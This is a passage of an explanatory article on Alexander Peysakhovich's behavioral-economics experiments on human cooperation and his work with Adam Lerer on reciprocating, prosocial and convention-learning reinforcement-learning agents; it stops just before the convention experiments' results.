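# Alexander Peysakhovich's research on cooperative and prosocial AI agents

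## Peysakhovich's career and experiments on human cooperation

Alexander Peysakhovich is a behavioral economist who became an artificial intelligence researcher. In both fields he studied much the same problem, how to get parties to cooperate when each has a reason not to. At Harvard he studied it in people, using economic games played for real money. At Facebook's AI laboratory he studied it in machines that learn and, mostly with Adam Lerer, designed software agents that cooperate with a willing partner but resist exploitation by an unwilling one.

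Both lines of work concern social dilemmas, where each participant gains by defecting but all do better if everyone cooperates. A fishing crew gains from a larger catch, for example, but every crew loses when the fish run out. Peysakhovich noted in a 2017 talk, *Towards cooperative AI*, that such situations are everywhere in real life. Artificial agents will face them too when they deal with people or each other, and an agent that has learned only to raise its own score has no reason to cooperate.

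### From Harvard to Facebook

Peysakhovich moved from Moscow to Philadelphia as a small boy and spent much of his childhood on board games, rolling dice to simulate how situations would turn out, according to a Pacific Standard profile, *Alexander Peysakhovich's Theory on Artificial Intelligence*. He studied mathematics and economics at New York University, graduated in 2009 and went to Harvard the same year, planning to do theory. His advisers, the Nobel laureate Al Roth and the economist Drew Fudenberg, pushed him towards data. Academic Tree, a user-edited record of who trained whom, dates his doctorate to 2013 (*Alexander Peysakhovich, Ph.D*). By June 2014 he was a postdoctoral researcher working with the mathematical biologist Martin Nowak and with David Rand, a psychologist and economist then at Yale, according to the Harvard Gazette (2014). Nowak and Rand co-wrote much of the work on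 human cooperation described below.

At Facebook, Peysakhovich first worked on the News Feed, the ranked stream of posts that users see, and then joined the AI laboratory. On his personal website, he lists applied projects such as detecting clickbait and measuring network effects. He describes his research aim as applying insights from behavioral economics and mechanism design (the design of rules that steer self-interested people towards good outcomes) to the design of artificial agents. The site still lists his position at Facebook, but its newest publications date from 2018, so it is a poor guide to his current work. dblp's *Alexander Peysakhovich*, an entry in a computer science bibliography, covers publications up to mid-2024. These turn towards markets and fair division and, most recently, image generation, but the entry lists no employer.

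### Games, equilibria and learning agents

One small example introduces most of the concepts that the later work needs. Two players choose at the same moment whether to cooperate or defect. Peysakhovich and Rand, in *Habits of Virtue*, paid laboratory subjects according to this table, in which the first number in each cell goes to the player choosing the row:

| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
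|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 4, 4 | 0, 5 |
| **Defect** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

A player gets one unit more by defecting than by cooperating, whether the partner cooperates (5 instead of 4) or defects (1 instead of 0). Two self-interested players therefore both defect and get 1 each, although they would get 4 each if both cooperated. This game is the Prisoner's Dilemma, the simplest social dilemma. Mutual defection is its only equilibrium, the only pair of strategies from which neither player gains by deviating alone.

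Repetition changes the picture. Suppose that after every round the same two players meet again with probability 7/8, which gives eight rounds on average. A player can now make cooperation conditional. The best-known way to do so is tit-for-tat: cooperate in the first round, then copy whatever the partner did in the round before. Two tit-for-tat players earn 4 in each of eight expected rounds, or 32. A tit-for-tat player who meets someone who always defects gets nothing in the first round and 1 in each of the seven expected rounds after that, while the defector gets 5 and then the same seven. Counting only the row player's expected total gives a second table:

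| | Partner plays tit-for-tat | Partner always defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Tit-for-tat** | 32 | 7 |
| **Always defect** | 12 | 8 |

Narrowing the choice to these two strategies turns the game from a Prisoner's Dilemma into a Stag Hunt, in which joint cooperation is stable and best for everyone, but cooperating alone is worse than defecting. (The name comes from a story about two hunters who can catch a stag together or a hare each alone; a hunter who goes after the stag without help catches nothing.) A Stag Hunt has two equilibria, one good and one poor, and the difficulty is reaching the good one. Economists often ask which strategy does better against a partner who is equally likely to play either. Here tit-for-tat averages 19.5 and constant defection 10, so cooperation is the safer choice as well as the better outcome.

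In another version of the game, Peysakhovich and Rand cut the chance of a further round to 1/8 and raised the reward for exploiting a cooperator from 5 to 6. A player who defects gains 2 immediately. Even if the partner retaliates forever, the expected loss is 3 units times 1/7 (the expected number of further rounds), or about 0.43, so no threat of retaliation can sustain cooperation. The manuscript gives the loss as 0.33, an error that does not affect the conclusion.

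Learning agents seldom get a table like these. In reinforcement learning, an agent acts, receives numerical rewards and adjusts its behavior to collect more of them. It learns a policy, a rule for choosing actions from what it observes. Game-playing agents often train by self-play, practicing against copies of themselves or each other. The games are usually Markov games, played over many steps, in which the players' actions change a shared state and yield rewards. Most video games fit that description. A Markov game generally has no single action that counts as defecting. Selfishness is a pattern across many small moves, so an agent playing something like tit-for-tat first has to work out whether its partner has defected.

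### Dispositions and habits

Experimenters measure cooperation in people with a handful of one-shot games between strangers. In the dictator game, one person receives 100 units and decides how much to give to a passive recipient. In the ultimatum game, the recipient can refuse the offer, in which case neither person gets anything. In the trust game, one player may pass 50 units to another, the experimenters triple the amount, and the receiver decides how much to send back. In the public goods game, four people each choose how much of 100 units to put into a common pot, which the experimenters multiply by 1.6 and split equally, so each unit contributed returns only 0.4 to the contributor.

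In 2014, Peysakhovich, Nowak and Rand studied whether a person's behavior in one of these games is related to their behavior in others, as it would have to be for the games to tell us much about character. In "Humans display a 'cooperative phenotype' that is domain general and temporally stable", they found that someone who cooperates in one kind of game tends to cooperate in others, and still does so later. Reviewing this and related evidence, Peysakhovich and Rand note that the amounts a person transfers to others correlate strongly across games, but not with the lowest ultimatum offer the person will accept. Generosity and willingness to pay to punish a stingy offer seem to be separate traits.

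*Habits of Virtue* examines where such dispositions come from, or at least what can shift them. In 2012 Peysakhovich and Rand had 96 people play repeated Prisoner's Dilemmas with a series of partners in a Harvard laboratory. Some sessions used the long games from the tables above, where cooperation pays, and others used the short games with the higher temptation, where it cannot last. Everyone made about fifty choices, and the experimenters adjusted the starting sums so that people from the cooperative sessions would not leave this stage richer. Then everyone played the same one-shot games, in which the earlier incentives no longer applied.

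The earlier experience affected how people behaved in these games. In the dictator game, people from the cooperative environment gave away 22.7% of their money, while people from the other environment gave away 9.5%. In the trust game, receivers from the two environments returned 33.7% and 22.1% respectively. The dictator result is stronger evidence of the effect, because the recipient does nothing and the giver has no move to anticipate. But since all the subjects had come through the same sessions, they might still have been judging their recipients by the partners they had just met. Peysakhovich and Rand therefore ran a further experiment online with 237 Americans, whose recipients had taken no part in the first stage and knew nothing of it. Subjects gave 27.4% after the long games and 16.5% after the short ones.

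A second laboratory experiment, with 122 new subjects, studied enforcement by letting people pay to reduce the earnings of someone who had treated a third person selfishly. Subjects from the cooperative environment were more likely to pay. Across the experiments, subjects from the uncooperative environment also reported less trust in people generally on a standard survey question.

This is good evidence that rules affect generosity beyond the situations they govern, because sessions were assigned their rules at random. The environments differed in both the length of the games and the temptation to defect, so the results cannot show which mattered more. The one-shot games also followed immediately, so the results do not show whether people would still be less generous a week after a session of defection, and the finding of stable dispositions is a reason for some caution about assuming they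 would. The two results can both be true, because an environment can raise or lower everyone's generosity without changing who is more generous than whom.

### Is intuition cooperative?

Peysakhovich and Rand explain the carry-over with the social heuristics hypothesis. It holds that people turn whatever behavior usually benefits them in daily life into an automatic default. For most people in rich countries that behavior is cooperation, since they deal with the same colleagues and neighbors repeatedly. In a one-shot game with a stranger, cooperating loses them money, and a person who stops to think will notice this and keep the money. Peysakhovich also co-wrote the 2014 paper that developed the hypothesis, "Social heuristics shape intuitive cooperation", with Rand as first author and five others.

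If the hypothesis is right, the first stage of *Habits of Virtue* should affect people who follow their intuitions more than people who override them. Peysakhovich and Rand sorted the subjects using three short problems with tempting wrong answers. (For example, if a patch of mold doubles daily and covers a loaf on day 12, it covered half on day 11, though many people first think of day 6.) The environment had a clear effect on later giving among the 65 people who missed at least one problem, but the experimenters could not detect an effect among the 31 who missed none. The second experiment showed the same pattern. But these groups are small, and the experimenters did not assign people to be intuitive, so those who solve such problems may also differ from the rest in other ways.

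A more direct test is to make people hurry. In *Spontaneous giving and calculated greed*, a set of ten studies that Peysakhovich did not co-author, Rand, Greene and Nowak (2012) found that people who decided faster cooperated more. In some of the studies, the experimenters made participants decide quickly. Later attempts to repeat the time-pressure finding had mixed results. In 2017, 21 laboratories in 12 countries tried to resolve the question together, using a plan fixed in advance and 3,596 participants.

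In *Registered Replication Report* (Bouwmeester, Verkoeijen and colleagues, 2017), each participant received $4 and chose how much to put into a pot that the experimenters doubled and shared among four people. Half had to decide within ten seconds, and the other half had to wait at least ten. With everyone included, the hurried group contributed 0.37 percentage points less than the group that waited, which amounts to no difference. In the 2012 data, the same calculation had shown the hurried group contributing 8.6 points more. Among only those who kept to the time limit, as in the original analysis, the hurried group contributed 10.37 points more, compared with 15.31 in 2012.

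The result therefore depends on which participants one counts. Of those told to hurry, 65.9% took too long, while 7.5% of those told to wait answered early. Excluding these participants can bias the result. If people who decide quickly tend to be more generous, removing the slow ones from the hurried group leaves a more generous group, and time pressure appears to increase generosity even if it has no effect. Bouwmeester and colleagues wrote that their data were consistent with selection bias and no causal effect.

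Rand, who had helped to plan the replication, replied alone. According to *Multilab Replication Project Examines Cooperation Under Time Pressure*, a summary by the journal's publisher, the Association for Psychological Science, Rand accepted that the null result raises "important questions about the existence of a causal effect". But Rand considered the data ambiguous, because a real effect would also appear only among people who had actually hurried, and offered further analyses to support a real effect. The point about the method is fair, since counting everyone tests the effect of telling people to hurry, and most of them did not. Rand had also pooled 51 studies in 2016 and found a positive link between intuition and cooperation in those where defecting always earns the most, as it does in this game, though results varied widely between studies. The argument continued after the replication.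 Improved tests support the hypothesis, according to the subtitle of a 2018 paper, *Is intuition really cooperative*.

The claim that people cooperate by reflex is therefore much less secure than it looked in 2014. However, the main finding of *Habits of Virtue*, which comes from comparing environments, stands even if the intuitive mechanism proposed to explain it turns out to be wrong. The study used no time limits and excluded no participants.

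### Voting to protect a shared resource

Cooperative habits and dispositions help little when a few people can ruin things for everyone. *Cooperating with the future*, a 2014 study by Hauser, Rand, Peysakhovich and Nowak, examined this problem with a game. Five players form a generation and share a pool of 100 units, from which each can take up to 20. If they take 50 or less in total, the pool refills for the next generation; otherwise it stays empty for good. Another generation follows with probability 0.8. Later players suffer from overuse but cannot reward or punish the earlier ones, so tit-for-tat cannot work.

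When players decided individually, 68% of them took no more than their fair share of 10 units, but the pools still collapsed. Of 18 games that went on to a second generation, 4 still had a full pool. By the third generation 2 did, and by the fourth none did. One player could be enough to cause this, because if four people take 10 units and one takes 20, the total is 60, which is more than the 50 units in five fair shares.

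In another 20 games, each player voted on how much everyone should take, and the median vote applied to all five. Every pool survived in every generation. Under this rule, three votes for 10 outweighed two votes for 20. Voting also made people more willing to cooperate, raising the share of cooperators by about 20 percentage points. Hauser and colleagues attribute this to conditional cooperators, people willing to hold back as long as others do too, who no longer had to fear holding back alone. When the experimenters let two of the five players ignore the vote, most of the benefit disappeared. In simulations that resampled the players' decisions, 84% of pools lasted 15 generations when the vote bound everyone, compared with 1.5% when two players could ignore it.

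Selfish voters would have emptied the pool, so voting works only where a majority is willing to sacrifice something. The players also knew the exact threshold, which users of a real fishery or forest often don't. The study also compares 128 countries and finds that the more democratic ones have more sustainable energy policies, but this correlation is weak evidence of cause. Other institutions seem to do less well. In *The effects of contemporaneous peer punishment on cooperation with the future*, Lohse and Waichman (2020) let members of a generation punish one another in a laboratory version of the game and found this only partially successful.

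### From human subjects to artificial agents

Reciprocity is the idea that carried over most directly into the work on AI. The agents Peysakhovich described in the 2017 talk start by cooperating, try to avoid being exploited, and forgive, meaning they try to return to mutual cooperation after it breaks down. They are also meant to be easy for a partner to understand. The same description fits the conditional cooperators in the voting study, as well as tit-for-tat. Peysakhovich and Lerer turned reciprocity into two algorithms, approximate Markov tit-for-tat (amTFT) and consequentialist conditional cooperation (CCC).

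Peysakhovich's work on stable differences between people is less directly connected to his research on AI agents. In 2016 Peysakhovich, Ziv Epstein and Rand reported that three behavioral types are enough to predict people's cooperative decisions with high accuracy. If partners differ in lasting ways, a partner's past behavior helps predict what the partner will do next, so an agent should observe its partner before committing to a strategy. An agent that treats every partner alike will either exploit the cooperators or let the selfish ones exploit it.

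People who grew up under one set of rules carry its habits into new settings, and a group of such people will have ways of doing things that a newcomer cannot deduce from the payoffs alone. Peysakhovich and Lerer's later work on conventions studies artificial agents in the newcomer's position. A 2018 paper by Peysakhovich alone brings the distinction between intuition and deliberation into reinforcement learning.

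The goals of Peysakhovich's research on AI agents came from the human experiments. Those experiments could not show that a machine would reach the goals, because a learning agent has to discover what cooperation looks like, which laboratory subjects already know. In the talk, Peysakhovich proposed reaching them with only a modification of ordinary self-play. Self-play can already produce a strong player for a purely competitive game, such as one from the Atari console, so the same method should be able to produce an agent that can handle a social dilemma.

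## Agents that cooperate only with cooperative partners

Ordinary self-play usually fails to produce cooperation in a social dilemma, even when the game repeats and the agents could learn tit-for-tat. In *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017) trained pairs of agents on a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma that gave each player −1 per round for mutual cooperation and −2 for mutual defection. Each agent could base its move on the previous round, which is all the memory tit-for-tat needs. Over 50 training runs, ordinary learners ended with an average score of −1.98 per round, almost the same as the −2 they would get from constant mutual defection.

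This happens because each agent treats the other as a fixed part of its surroundings. Early in training, the partner does not yet reward cooperation or punish defection, so defecting earns more and both agents learn to do it. Once both always defect, an agent that cooperates alone earns less.

One remedy is to give each agent in self-play the sum of both players' rewards, which teaches the pair to cooperate. But each agent then cooperates with everyone, including a partner that takes advantage of it. Peysakhovich and Lerer therefore trained both cooperative and selfish behavior and worked out rules for switching between them.

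### Approximate Markov tit-for-tat

In *Maintaining cooperation in complex social dilemmas using deep reinforcement learning*, Lerer and Peysakhovich (2017) built amTFT from two policies that the agent learns through self-play before it meets its partner. It learns a defecting policy when each player is trained on its own reward and a cooperative policy when both are trained on the sum of their rewards.

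The agent starts the game with the cooperative policy. At each step it compares the partner's action with the one the cooperative policy would have chosen for the partner. If they differ, the agent simulates the game after each action, assuming that both players cooperate from then on. The difference in the partner's simulated reward is what the partner gained by its choice. The partner gains a lot by grabbing something a cooperative player would have left alone, but almost nothing by taking a different route to the same place.

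The agent adds up these gains in a running total, the partner's debit. When the debit passes a set limit, the agent switches to the defecting policy for k steps, then wipes the debit and goes back to cooperating. It finds k by simulation too, looking for the shortest punishment that costs the partner more than it gained. The cost of a punishment is:

(partner's expected reward if both cooperate from now on) − (partner's expected reward if both defect for k steps and then cooperate)

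The paper's main text prints these two terms in the opposite order, but the proof in the appendix has them this way round.

The Prisoner's Dilemma from *Habits of Virtue* is the simplest case. A partner that defects once gets a payoff of 5 instead of 4. One round of mutual defection then gives it 1 instead of 4, so one round of punishment is enough, and amTFT behaves much like tit-for-tat. In a video game, the punishment may have to last much longer because a few steps of defection may not lower the partner's payoff.

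Lerer and Peysakhovich proved that if the agent knows these values exactly, its partner can do no better than to cooperate whenever amTFT is cooperating. During a punishment, the partner's best response is to defect until the punishment ends and then cooperate. Two players who start out cooperating therefore never have a reason to stop.

The proof relies on some assumptions about the game. Mutual cooperation has to be better for both players than mutual defection, or the agent would have nothing to withhold. While the agent is punishing, the partner must have no better reply than defecting as well; otherwise it could respond in some other way and lose little from the punishment. Cooperative policies must also be interchangeable, so that any cooperative policy for one player works with any cooperative policy for the other. Driving doesn't meet this condition, because keeping left and keeping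 right are both cooperative policies, but a driver who keeps left can collide with one who keeps right.

Neural networks only approximate the policies and values in the proof. A partner that intends to cooperate will often act slightly differently from the agent's cooperative policy. The debit limit is meant to keep these small differences from triggering punishment.

### Coins and three measures of success

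The main test was a game called Coins. Two agents, one red and one blue, move around a grid on which red and blue coins appear at random. Picking up any coin earns 1 point, but if the coin is the other agent's color, the other agent loses 2. If both agents grab every coin they can, about half the coins each one takes are the other's color, so gains and losses cancel out. If each takes only its own color, both do well. But an agent can gain a point by taking one more coin, whatever the other agent does.

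Lerer and Peysakhovich scored each strategy with three measures:

- SelfMatch is the reward the strategy earns against another agent using the same strategy.
- Safety is the reward it earns against a defector, minus what a defector earns against a defector. A negative number means that the strategy lets a defector exploit it.
- IncentC is what a partner earns by cooperating with the strategy, minus what the partner earns by defecting against it. A positive number means that cooperation is the better choice for the partner.

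The following table applies these definitions to the average rewards from the Coins tournament.

| Strategy | SelfMatch | Safety | IncentC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 68 | −56 − 2 = −58 | 68 − 109 = −41 |
| Always defect | 2 | 2 − 2 = 0 | −56 − 2 = −58 |
| amTFT | 63 | −14 − 2 = −16 | 65 − 32 = 33 |

A pure cooperator gets the best result with its own kind, 68 points, but a defector earns 109 at its expense. The amTFT agent gives up only 5 of those 68 points and makes cooperation the better choice for its partner, who earns 65 by cooperating and 32 by defecting. A defector can still exploit it somewhat, because it has to cooperate first and see some evidence before it reacts. In Coins, it loses 16 points against a defector this way.

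IncentC covers only two partners, one that always cooperates and one that always defects. A partner that can adapt might profit from a strategy in between. Lerer and Peysakhovich tested this in Coins by training a learner that maximized only its own score against a fixed amTFT agent. It learned to cooperate. This is better evidence than the tournament because nobody chose the learner's strategy. The same retraining did not work in the second game, a version of Pong, so it is unclear how often an amTFT agent can teach a partner in practice. Even if cooperation is the partner's best response, the partner has to find it by trial and error.

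### When the partner's actions are hidden

amTFT depends on seeing what the partner does. Peysakhovich and Lerer (2017), in *Consequentialist Conditional Cooperation in Social Dilemmas with Imperfect Information*, dropped that requirement. A CCC agent watches only its own reward. If its average so far is above a threshold, it follows the cooperative policy, and otherwise it follows the defecting one. The threshold lies between what the agent would earn if both players cooperated and what it would earn as a cooperator facing a defector:

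threshold = (1 − slack) × (reward under mutual cooperation) + slack × (reward when exploited)

The slack is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how lenient the agent is. In the Prisoner's Dilemma above, where an exploited cooperator gets 0, a slack of 0.1 gives a threshold of 0.9 × 4 + 0.1 × 0 = 3.6. After 20 rounds of mutual cooperation, the agent has 80 points and an average of 4. If the partner then starts defecting, the average falls to 3.81, then 3.64, then 3.48, so the agent starts defecting after the third bad round.

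The partner can make up for this by cooperating while the agent defects, which gives the agent 5 points a round. Three such rounds raise the agent's average back above 3.6, and cooperation resumes. Peysakhovich and Lerer call this "giving flowers to apologize". Over the six rounds the partner earns 15 points, compared with the 24 it would have earned by cooperating throughout.

A long record of cooperation makes the agent slow to react to defection. After 200 good rounds instead of 20, the partner in the example could defect 23 times before the average fell below the threshold. amTFT, by contrast, responds to recent gains however well the partner behaved before.

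Peysakhovich and Lerer proved two long-run guarantees for CCC. If the partner always follows a cooperative policy, both players' average rewards approach those of mutual cooperation. If the partner's behavior leaves the CCC agent below the threshold, the partner's average reward is no higher than under mutual defection. Neither guarantee covers a partner that defects occasionally without pushing the CCC agent below the threshold. In the example, a partner that defects in slightly fewer than one round in ten could earn almost 4.1 per round without retaliation. A smaller slack reduces what such a partner can gain but makes the agent more likely to punish a cooperative partner after bad luck.

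The guarantees also require the game to be "reward-ergodic", meaning that long-run average rewards do not depend on where the game starts, so nothing the players do early on can permanently lower their rewards. The voting experiment by Hauser and colleagues would break this condition, because its shared pool stayed empty for good once a generation had overused it.

Real games are also finite and noisy, so the agent needs a threshold that changes as the game goes on. To compute it, the agent simulates one batch of games between two cooperators and another between a cooperator and a defector. It then uses a low result from the first batch, such as the 10th percentile, instead of the average, so that a cooperative but unlucky partner usually stays above the threshold.

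The main test was Fishery, a game in which two agents live on opposite sides of a lake and cannot see each other. Young fish appear on each side and swim across, maturing on the way. A young fish is worth 1 point and a mature fish 3, so an agent that lets a young fish go gives up 1 point and offers its partner 3. Selfish self-play produced agents that tried to catch everything. Peysakhovich and Lerer trained 50 pairs of agents under each reward scheme and matched them with partners they had never trained with. CCC agents kept cooperating with cooperators, soon stopped defectors from fully exploiting them, and did well with each other. An amTFT agent could not play this game, because it needs to judge its partner's actions and could not see them.

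### Intentions and outcomes in Pong

Peysakhovich and Lerer compared CCC and amTFT in the Pong Player's Dilemma, a version of the Atari game in which a player who scores gets a reward of 1 and the opponent gets −2. The players' combined reward is highest when neither scores, and agents trained on the sum of both players' rewards learned to hit the ball gently back and forth.

They then made the game risky. A player who concedes a point loses 20 one time in ten and nothing otherwise. The expected loss is still 2, so a selfish player has the same incentive to score as before. Games lasted 1,000 time steps.

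| Game | Strategy | SelfMatch | Safety | IncentC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard Pong | CCC | 0 | −4.6 | 3.3 |
| Standard Pong | amTFT | −1.6 | −5.2 | 2.6 |
| Risky Pong | CCC | −0.2 | −12.2 | −5.7 |
| Risky Pong | amTFT | −3.6 | −3.1 | 2.5 |

In standard Pong, CCC did at least as well as amTFT on every measure while needing much less computation. CCC can compute its thresholds in advance, but amTFT has to keep assessing the consequences of the partner's moves, using either a learned estimate or simulation.

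CCC failed in risky Pong, where its IncentC of −5.7 means that a partner did better by defecting. After a defector scores five points, there is still a 59% chance that its opponent has lost nothing. Until a loss occurs, the CCC agent's rewards look the same as they would with a cooperator, and by then much of a short game may be over. The amTFT agent judges each move by its expected consequences, which are the same as in the standard game, so it does not have to wait for a loss.

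Judging expected consequences also has a drawback. Two amTFT agents did worse together than two CCC agents in both versions of Pong, and pure cooperators scored 0 and −0.7 with each other, so the amTFT agents were probably punishing each other by mistake. Simulations of rare, large losses are noisy, so an agent needs many simulations to get a reliable estimate.

People face the same choice between judging intentions and judging outcomes. Peysakhovich and Lerer describe an experiment in which one person divides money with another by choosing between two dice. One die usually gives an even split and the other an unfair one. Someone who judges intentions would look at which die the person chose, but the subjects relied heavily on how the die landed. Peysakhovich and Lerer took this as support for the social heuristics hypothesis and concluded that artificial agents would need to combine evidence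 about intentions and outcomes.

### Learning to shape a partner

Foerster and colleagues took a different approach, called learning with opponent-learning awareness (LOLA). A LOLA agent calculates how its policy will affect the partner's next learning step and adjusts the policy to steer that step to its own benefit. Without being given a cooperative policy, pairs of LOLA agents learned to play tit-for-tat in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and averaged −1.06, compared with −1.98 for ordinary learners. In Coins, about 80% of the coins they picked up were their own color. Foerster and colleagues objected that Lerer and Peysakhovich had written reciprocity into their algorithm by hand, which made it less general. That objection is fair, but LOLA assumes knowledge of the partner's learning rule and looks only one update ahead, as *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (2025) notes. It also influences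 a partner over many games, while amTFT and CCC have to deal with a stranger within a single game.

Newer methods need less information about the partner. In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) trained agents against varied partners whose behavior they had to infer during play. The agents learned to cooperate with each other without any built-in model of how a partner learns. In *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025) trained language-model agents with a successor of LOLA. A selfish learner trained against the finished agent came to cooperate, as the learner in Coins had with amTFT, although two of the eight original training runs had ended in greedy play. In *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games*, Lee, Wang and colleagues (2026) built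 an agent that learns only from its own experience and cooperates with copies of itself in 93.4% of rounds. However, it got an ordinary learner to cooperate in 92.9% of rounds while cooperating in only 16.4% itself. An agent that learns to influence others for its own benefit may well learn to exploit them, whereas amTFT and CCC are less general but cooperate by default.

### Where the guarantees stop

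Both of Peysakhovich and Lerer's methods make selfishness unprofitable, so they deter only partners who care about their own reward. A partner willing to accept losses to do damage has no reason to respond to punishment. Peysakhovich and Lerer acknowledged that CCC gives no general guarantee against such an adversary.

The methods are also designed for two players. With three, A may be able to help only B, B only C, and C only A. Everyone gains if all three help, but B cannot repay or punish A, so ordinary tit-for-tat never gets started. *Tackling Asymmetric and Circular Sequential Social Dilemmas with Reinforcement Learning* (Le Gléau, Lemlouma and colleagues, 2022) extended amTFT to such circles by having each agent track who can help whom and who is actually doing so. In a four-player coin-collecting game, these agents did better than selfish ones but had trouble detecting the pattern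 of cooperation accurately.

Training either kind of agent also requires knowing the partner's rewards. A CCC agent learns its cooperative policy by training on the sum of both players' rewards, but needs only its own rewards during play. An amTFT agent uses the partner's rewards during play too.

Maximizing the players' total payoff is an obvious meaning of cooperation in a symmetric game like Coins, but many situations are lopsided. In *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI*, Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues (2021) studied a game with two good outcomes. One gives the players 4 and 1, which is the larger total, and the other gives them 2 each, which is fairer. If the players fail to agree, they get nothing. When the researchers paired amTFT agents trained on different ideas of the common good, cooperation often broke down. In a lopsided version of Coins, an agent treated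 its partner's attempts at a fairer division as defection and punished them.

Stastny and colleagues had some success with agents that accept several definitions of cooperation and check whether the partner is following one of them before punishing it. But a flexible agent ends up accepting the definition of any partner that insists on only one, so the flexibility that helps it cooperate also makes it easier to exploit.

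## Reaching the better equilibrium and learning a group's conventions

amTFT and CCC work by threatening to withhold cooperation. A Stag Hunt calls for no threats, because nobody gains by leaving a joint hunt. Even so, learning agents tend to end up in the poorer equilibrium, where both play safe. Peysakhovich and Lerer (2017), in *Prosocial learning agents solve generalized Stag Hunts better than selfish ones*, looked for a change to a single agent that would make the better one more likely.

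### Why learners play it safe

In their version of the game, each player either hunts or forages. The first payoff in each cell goes to the player choosing the row:

| | Partner hunts | Partner forages |
|---|---|---|
| **Hunt** | h, h | g, c |
| **Forage** | c, g | m, m |

The payoffs satisfy h > c ≥ m > g, so hunting together is best and hunting alone is worst.

Suppose an agent believes its partner will hunt with probability p. On average, hunting then earns ph + (1 − p)g and foraging earns pc + (1 − p)m. The two are equal at a critical belief, p*, and the agent hunts only if p is higher. With h = 2, m = c = 1 and g = −2, p* is 0.75, so an agent that thinks its partner is 70% likely to hunt will forage.

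Each agent then updates its belief after seeing what the partner did. If both start above p*, they hunt and grow more confident, whereas if both start below it, they forage and grow less confident. An equilibrium's basin of attraction is the set of starting points from which learning leads to it. Joint hunting has the smaller basin in this example, and untrained agents are likely to start outside it. They act more or less at random, so a partner hunts about half the time, too rarely to make hunting worthwhile.

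### Giving weight to the partner's reward

Peysakhovich and Lerer changed what the agent tries to maximize:

(1 − α) × own reward + α × partner's reward

The prosociality α is 0 for a selfish agent and 0.5 for one that weighs both rewards equally. It makes no difference to the value of hunting or foraging together, since both players then get the same. But hunting alone is now worth (1 − α)g + αc, and foraging while the partner hunts is worth (1 − α)c + αg. With these values, the critical belief becomes:

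p* = [(m − g) − α(c − g)] / (h + m − g − c)

Since c is larger than g, p* falls as α rises. In the example, raising α from 0 to 0.5 halves p* from 0.75 to 0.375. The agent gives less weight to its own loss from hunting alone and some weight to the loss it causes by leaving its partner to hunt alone.

If starting beliefs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the outcomes divide up as follows:

| | Both hunt from the start | Both forage from the start | Depends on how each agent learns |
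|---|---|---|---|
| **Both selfish** | 6% | 56% | 38% |
| **One with α = 0.5** | 16% | 28% | 56% |
| **Both with α = 0.5** | 39% | 14% | 47% |

A single prosocial agent helps because its partner learns from what it sees. The partner still won't hunt until it believes there is a 0.75 chance that the other agent will, but it is now more likely to meet an agent that hunts, which raises that belief. The prosocial agent also benefits in purely selfish terms, because it more often receives h instead of m.

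Peysakhovich and Lerer proved that the basin of joint hunting grows with either player's prosociality, and that once α reaches (m − g)/(c − g), foraging is never better than hunting, whatever the partner does. This threshold is 1 whenever m = c, as in the example, so the agent would have to ignore its own reward completely. Equal concern for both players meets the threshold only if a lone hunter and a forager together earn at least as much as two foragers. Otherwise, it makes joint hunting more likely but doesn't guarantee it.

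### Where one prosocial agent is enough

Peysakhovich and Lerer first trained pairs of agents on the payoffs above while varying g, the payoff for hunting alone. Making one agent prosocial worked almost as well as making both prosocial.

With five players, the result depended on who played with whom. In a star network, where four agents each play only with the one in the center, making the central agent prosocial greatly improved the odds that the whole group would hunt. When everyone played with everyone else, one prosocial agent had little influence.

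Prosociality failed altogether in the weak-link game. Five players each choose an effort from 0 to 5, and each receives a multiple of the lowest effort in the group, minus a penalty for their own effort. The group did poorly even when all five agents were prosocial and the multiple was high. Any effort above the group's lowest is wasted, so a generous player cannot make up for someone else's low effort.

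The remaining experiments used games with many steps, in which agents had to discover how to hunt by moving around. In Harvest, a young plant gives 1 point to whoever picks it, while a mature one gives 2 points to both players. Having one prosocial agent helped in this game because agents moving at random often come across mature plants, and once one agent waits for plants to mature, the other easily learns to wait too.

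In Markov Stag Hunt, making one agent prosocial made little difference. Both agents get 5 points if they step on the stag together, but an agent that does so alone loses points. The stag moves towards the nearest agent, so that agent tends to run into it before its partner arrives. Even a prosocial agent therefore learns to avoid the stag. In a version where the stag ran away, the agents never learned to hunt, because they almost never reached it at the same time by chance.

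Peysakhovich and Lerer also warned that prosocial agents have drawbacks. In a social dilemma, a partner can exploit a prosocial agent, a problem amTFT and CCC are meant to prevent. An agent often has little effect on its partner's reward, so including that reward adds noise and can slow learning. If the partner does not adapt enough to learn to hunt, the agent does better by being selfish.

### Learning which convention a group follows

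Prosociality does not help agents choose between driving on the left and driving on the right, since every driver already wants to do what the others do. Agents that train together will settle on one side and score well, but they may crash when they join a group that uses the other. A high score in training is therefore weak evidence of how well an agent will do with strangers.

Lerer and Peysakhovich (2019), in *Learning Existing Social Conventions via Observationally Augmented Self-Play*, gave the newcomer a few observations of the group it was about to join. Each observation records a situation and what a member of the group did in it. Their method, OSP, trains agents in self-play to maximize:

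expected reward + λ × (sum of the log-probabilities of the observed actions under the agent's policy)

λ sets the weight given to the observations. (The paper's printed loss function has a sign error, but the aim is clear from the text.) The agent learns how to drive through self-play and uses the observations to learn which side of the road the group drives on. The method assumes that the group is already in some equilibrium, which rules out most of the policies that would fit so few observations.

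Lerer and Peysakhovich proved a theorem for a simpler procedure in which two players take turns switching to the best reply to each other's policy. The players start from random policies, except that they use the observed action wherever there is one. If this process always converges, and a player's best reply moves closer to a convention as the partner's behavior does, then observations never shrink the basin of attraction of the group's convention, and the right observation enlarges it.

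In the theorem, the observations affect only the starting point. Forcing an agent to copy them throughout training could create equilibria that the real game does not have. Suppose five agents each choose A or B and earn a point for every other agent that makes the same choice. If one of them must always choose A, the other four can settle on B, but the fifth would switch to B if it could. OSP keeps imitating during training, so in principle it could create such false equilibria unless λ shrinks to zero over time. A constant λ caused no apparent problems in the experiments.

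The experiments compared OSP with self-play and with pure imitation of the same observations:

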